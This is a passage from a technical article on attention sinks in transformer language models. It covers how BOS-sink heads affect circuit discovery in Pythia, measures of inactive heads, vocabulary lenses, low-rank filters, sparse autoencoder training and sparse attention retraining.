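| Pythia-160M | 89.9% | 22.4% | 0.9% |
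| Pythia-410M | 96.0% | 76.7% | 3.4% |

Removing the BOS-sink edges caused drops of about 67 and 19 percentage points, compared with 89 and 93 for random edges. The sink heads therefore matter less than an average part of the circuit, but they are not dispensable. The random comparison is also a weak test, because copying requires several steps in sequence and a large random deletion will almost certainly break one of them.

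The label "BOS-sink" refers to heads, not to the attention link between a token and BOS. A head qualifies if it gives BOS more than 30% of its attention at the position of the prediction and no other pattern clearly dominates. Such a head may still give almost 70% of its attention to other tokens. More than half the heads in both models qualify, and some probably help with the copying directly.

The replacement method supports the same conclusion. The clean and corrupted prompts differ only in the five repeated words, so BOS has the same keys and values in both. A head that attended almost entirely to BOS in both runs would output nearly the same vector each time, so swapping the outputs would do no harm. At least some of the removed connections must therefore carry signals that differ between the two prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues think that these connections suppress competing signals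 rather than carry the target word. That would fit a head that attends almost entirely to BOS on the clean prompt and to other tokens on the corrupted one, but they did not examine individual heads for this.

A researcher can fade sink heads in a diagram of the copied word's route if the caption gives the accuracy of the reduced circuit. But the reduced circuit doesn't adequately explain the behaviour, since it keeps only a quarter of the full circuit's accuracy in the 160M model and four fifths in the 410M model. It is unknown whether the loss of accuracy keeps shrinking in larger models, because testing the 1B and 1.4B models required too much memory. A safer simplification is to fix each sink head's output at its average. If accuracy holds, the diagram can show all of these heads as one constant input.

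The scoring method can hide how much accuracy is lost by pruning a circuit. Many studies keep all outgoing connections of any component that has at least one connection in the circuit, so a sink head whose connections are mostly pruned still sends its output through all of them. When the connections shared by Pythia-1.4B's circuits across all word frequencies were scored this way, accuracy was 97%, but it was 12% with only the selected connections active.

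Sink heads also make circuits look more different than they are. Connections that ACDC selected for only one word frequency belonged disproportionately to BOS-sink heads and heads with diffuse attention. Only 1–2% of these connections appeared in all three repeated runs, and the connections improved accuracy almost as much on other frequencies as on the one they were selected for. Two circuit diagrams that differ mainly in their sink heads are therefore weak evidence that the model uses two mechanisms. Keeping only connections that most runs select removes much of this noise.

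The choice of replacement matters for the whole circuit too. When the researchers replaced all deleted signals with zeros, circuit accuracy fell below 0.5% in the models with at least 410 million parameters. When they used average signals instead, circuits across the five models scored between 14% and 68%. Zeroing deletes every constant contribution, including those of constant sinks, while the other two methods largely preserve them. Zeroing also puts the network in a state far from any that occurred in training, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these two changes on accuracy.

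### When is a head inactive?

A high sink share may not be enough reason to call a head inactive and leave it out of an analysis. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares this criterion with several others. The last column of the table below lists a weakness of each.

| Measure for each head | Inactive if | Possible error |
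|---|---|---|
| Average attention to the first token | High | The sink may pass on a long vector |
| Average entropy of the attention weights | Low | A head that copies from one relevant token also has low entropy |
| Length of the first token's value vector | Low | The head may attend to other tokens |
| Average length of all value vectors | Low | A single long vector can dominate the output |
| Length of the output at the last token | Low | The head may be active earlier in the text |
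| Average length of the output | Low | The head may be active at a few positions |

Each measure also has a version that divides by the average of the heads in the same layer, which makes 12 measures in total. The researchers set the outputs of the selected heads to zero in 14 Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 models and tested the models on MMLU. They counted how many heads they could silence while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original.

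Attention to the first token identified 4.6% of heads on average, compared with 12.2% for the best of the other measures for each model. The gap was widest in the OLMo-2 models. In one of them, attention to the first token identified 1.7% of heads, while output length identified 19.0%. Attention to the first token did slightly better than any other measure in Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-14B.

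The comparison somewhat favours the alternatives, because the researchers picked the best of 11 measures for each model on the same benchmark. Still, one measure, the average output length relative to the layer, came first in 8 of the 14 models and among the top three in 13. The measures also differ in which heads they select. When each measure was set to flag about 10% of heads in Llama-3.1-8B, attention to the first token flagged fewer than a fifth of the heads flagged by any measure of value vectors or outputs.

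Sink share can misjudge how active a head is in both directions. Suppose a head's ordinary value vectors have length 10 and its sink's value vector has length 3. If the head puts 95% of its attention on the sink, the sink alone contributes a vector of length about 2.9, which may be a constant that later layers need. Another head gives the first token only 20% of its attention, but all its value vectors have length 0.1, so its output can't be longer than 0.1. Judged by sink share, the first head looks inactive and the second looks active, but the reverse is closer to the truth.

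The criterion is also unstable across datasets. To flag 15% of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had to set the threshold for attention to the first token at 0.077 on MMLU, 0.109 on WinoGrande (pronoun resolution) and 0.265 on PIQA (everyday physical reasoning). The MMLU threshold would flag a head with 8% of its attention on the first token, which is hardly a sink head. The thresholds for relative output length varied less, at 0.457, 0.473 and 0.435.

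The location of the flagged heads also varied by benchmark. On MMLU, they were concentrated in late layers, with more than 60% of the heads in layer 23. On PIQA, many were in early layers, with more than half of the heads in layer 3. Text length may explain part of this difference, because a sink tends to hold a larger average share of attention in a short text. The MMLU and WinoGrande prompts contained five worked examples, while the PIQA prompts contained none.

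A head can also be dormant on a dataset that lacks the inputs that activate it, as with the Llama 2 head that is active on code but dormant on Wikipedia. Even when those inputs are present, averaging over the text can hide the head's activity. If the sink receives 0.99 of the head's attention at 99 positions and 0.02 at one, the average is still 0.98, although the head is fully active at that one position. Averaging the length of the head's output vector can hide this activity too, so it helps to report the maximum length as well.

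Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose which heads to silence separately for each input. Their 12% therefore estimates how much of the attention computation is unnecessary at any one time, not which heads a developer can permanently delete. Fine-tuning barely changed the distribution of scores in their models, but two models can have the same distribution with different inactive heads, so a head labelled inactive in a base model needs checking in the chat version.

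### Vocabulary projections and low-rank filters

The dark signal that marks the sink in Llama 2 has little effect on the logit lens's scores. The lens can also mislead at the sink because it normalizes the vector before applying the unembedding matrix. Suppose the dark part of the BOS vector has length 1,000 and the rest has length 10. Normalization divides by a length of about 1,000, so the visible part ends up 100 times shorter than it would be without the dark signal. The dark part itself adds little to the scores, so the differences between vocabulary items nearly vanish. Flat scores at BOS are then a side effect of the vector's length, not evidence that the model is uncertain about the next word.

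The list is more reliable for ordinary tokens, but the experiments on Qwen3-8B showed that some of these tokens hold dark signals that help a model copy from its context. Cancedda's ratio of the length of the dark part to the length of the rest is useful to print next to the list, because a high ratio means that the words describe only a small part of the vector.

Another check is to use a tuned lens, which first passes the vector through a linear map trained separately for each layer to reproduce the model's final prediction. The map can move information out of the dark directions, so the tuned lens can detect signals that the plain lens misses. Bayat Makou and colleagues used both lenses to find the depth at which Pythia models settle on the copied word. The plain lens was adequate for this question, since both lenses showed the models settling on rare words later than frequent ones, and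 the estimated delay differed between lenses by at most about a quarter.

Low-rank filtering keeps only some directions of the residual stream, either to compress a model or to find out which directions matter. In Llama 2, a filter that drops the directions with the smallest effect on the vocabulary destroys the sink. The resulting loss reflects both the damage to the sink and the effect the filter was meant to test.

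Cancedda's sink-preserving filter avoids this by keeping the darkest 5% of directions. It also worked on computer code and in the 7B and 70B models. The 13B model's text stayed coherent wherever the filter was applied in the network, as long as it removed only 10–20% of the directions. An alternative is to filter every position except BOS.

Filters based on activations tend to have the opposite problem. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which vectors vary most, and a single very long BOS vector can determine the first component. The filter then preserves the sink, but the reported figure for retained variation mostly reflects that one token. Leaving BOS out of the analysis corrects the figure, and the original BOS vector should then go back into the model unfiltered.

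### Sparse autoencoders and the BOS vector

A sparse autoencoder approximates each residual stream vector as a sum of a few learned directions, called features, which researchers try to interpret. Training minimizes the squared difference between the original vector and the sum, so long vectors count far more in training than short ones.

Suppose that in a text of 1,024 tokens, the BOS vector has length 1,000 and every other token's vector has length 10. BOS then accounts for 91% of the total squared length. An autoencoder that reproduced the BOS vector perfectly and returned zero for every other token would seem to capture 91% of the signal, even though it had learned nothing about the text.

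*Gemma Scope* (2024), a large public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, excludes BOS, end-of-text and padding tokens from training. It also divides all vectors by one fixed number so that their average squared length is 1. In the example, that number would be 10 without BOS and about 33 with it, so including BOS would shrink the ordinary tokens' vectors to less than a third of their intended length.

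*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), by contrast, trains autoencoders for ten models, from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-70B, on five million token vectors that include the models' default special tokens and exclude only padding. Comparing two autoencoders' reconstruction scores requires knowing what data each was trained on.

An autoencoder trained without BOS vectors reconstructs them unreliably. If a researcher puts reconstructions back into the model at every position, the distorted BOS vector may weaken the sinks in all later layers, and the researcher will wrongly attribute the damage to the features. Keeping the original vector at BOS prevents this.

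In some models, excluding special tokens is also not enough. GPT-2 can form its sink at an ordinary opening word, and Llama 2 7B has massive activations at the first full stop or line break. A rule based on vector length would catch these tokens, but researchers who use one should report which tokens it removes, since a sink later in the text might hold content.

Vector length distorts the features even without extreme tokens. A standard autoencoder selects features by the dot product of the token vector with each feature's direction, which grows with the vector's length. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) compares this rule with one that uses only the angle. The standard autoencoder's features that had no counterpart in the angle-based one were active 22 times as often on the longest quarter of token vectors as on the shortest quarter. On those long vectors, the standard autoencoder's reconstruction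 was 9.5 times as long as the input, compared with 0.55 times for the angle-based one. These results are not specific to BOS, so dropping BOS from the training data would not remove the bias.

### Retraining a model to attend sparsely

Instead of correcting for sinks, researchers can retrain the model so that most of them disappear. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, gave every connection between two tokens a gate $g_{ij}$ that is either open or closed:

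$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} g_{ij} \, \alpha_{ij} \, v_j, \qquad P(g_{ij} = 1) = \sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)$$

Training reduces the expected number of open gates while the prediction loss stays below a set target, and the pressure to close gates eases if the loss rises above it. After retraining, 0.22% of the attention connections in GPT-2 and 0.44% in OLMo-7B were open. The loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50 in GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 in OLMo-7B.

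Attention to BOS remained high through the later layers of the dense GPT-2, but in the sparse version it was mostly confined to the first three layers and was close to zero from layer 5 on (counting from zero). With far fewer than one open connection per position, most heads in the sparse version add nothing at most positions, and they no longer need a sink to do so. The no-op account predicts this for heads that can switch themselves off.

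The sink may persist in a less visible form. The gates act after softmax, and the remaining weights are not rescaled, so a token whose gate is closed still counts in the denominator and can reduce the weights of other tokens. If the measured attention includes only what passes the gates, BOS could have disappeared from the attention map while still limiting other tokens' weights, as it did before.

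The retrained models are much easier to analyse. Draye and colleagues needed 61 heads in the dense model to explain 90% of GPT-2's preference for the right answer on a copying prompt, but only 9 in the sparse one. Across tasks, the sparse circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5 to 97 times fewer connections. The drop in connections is partly automatic, since almost all of them are closed before the search begins, so the drop in heads is better evidence that the computation became simpler.

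However, the analysis describes the retrained model, which differs from the original. On two standard tasks, the dense and sparse versions of GPT-2 shared only 40–50% of their most important heads. For individual attention connections, the overlap was 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly paired heads. Retraining also took 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 for OLMo-7B on one high-end graphics processor, with texts of only 64 and 512 tokens, respectively. In a first test at 8,192 tokens, a sparse Llama 3.2 1B found hidden facts in long texts about as well as a dense one.

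Sparse retraining is therefore a good option when the retrained model can replace the original. Researchers who need to explain the original dense model can treat a sparse circuit as a hypothesis about which heads to examine, but they have to test it by intervening on that model with its sinks in place.
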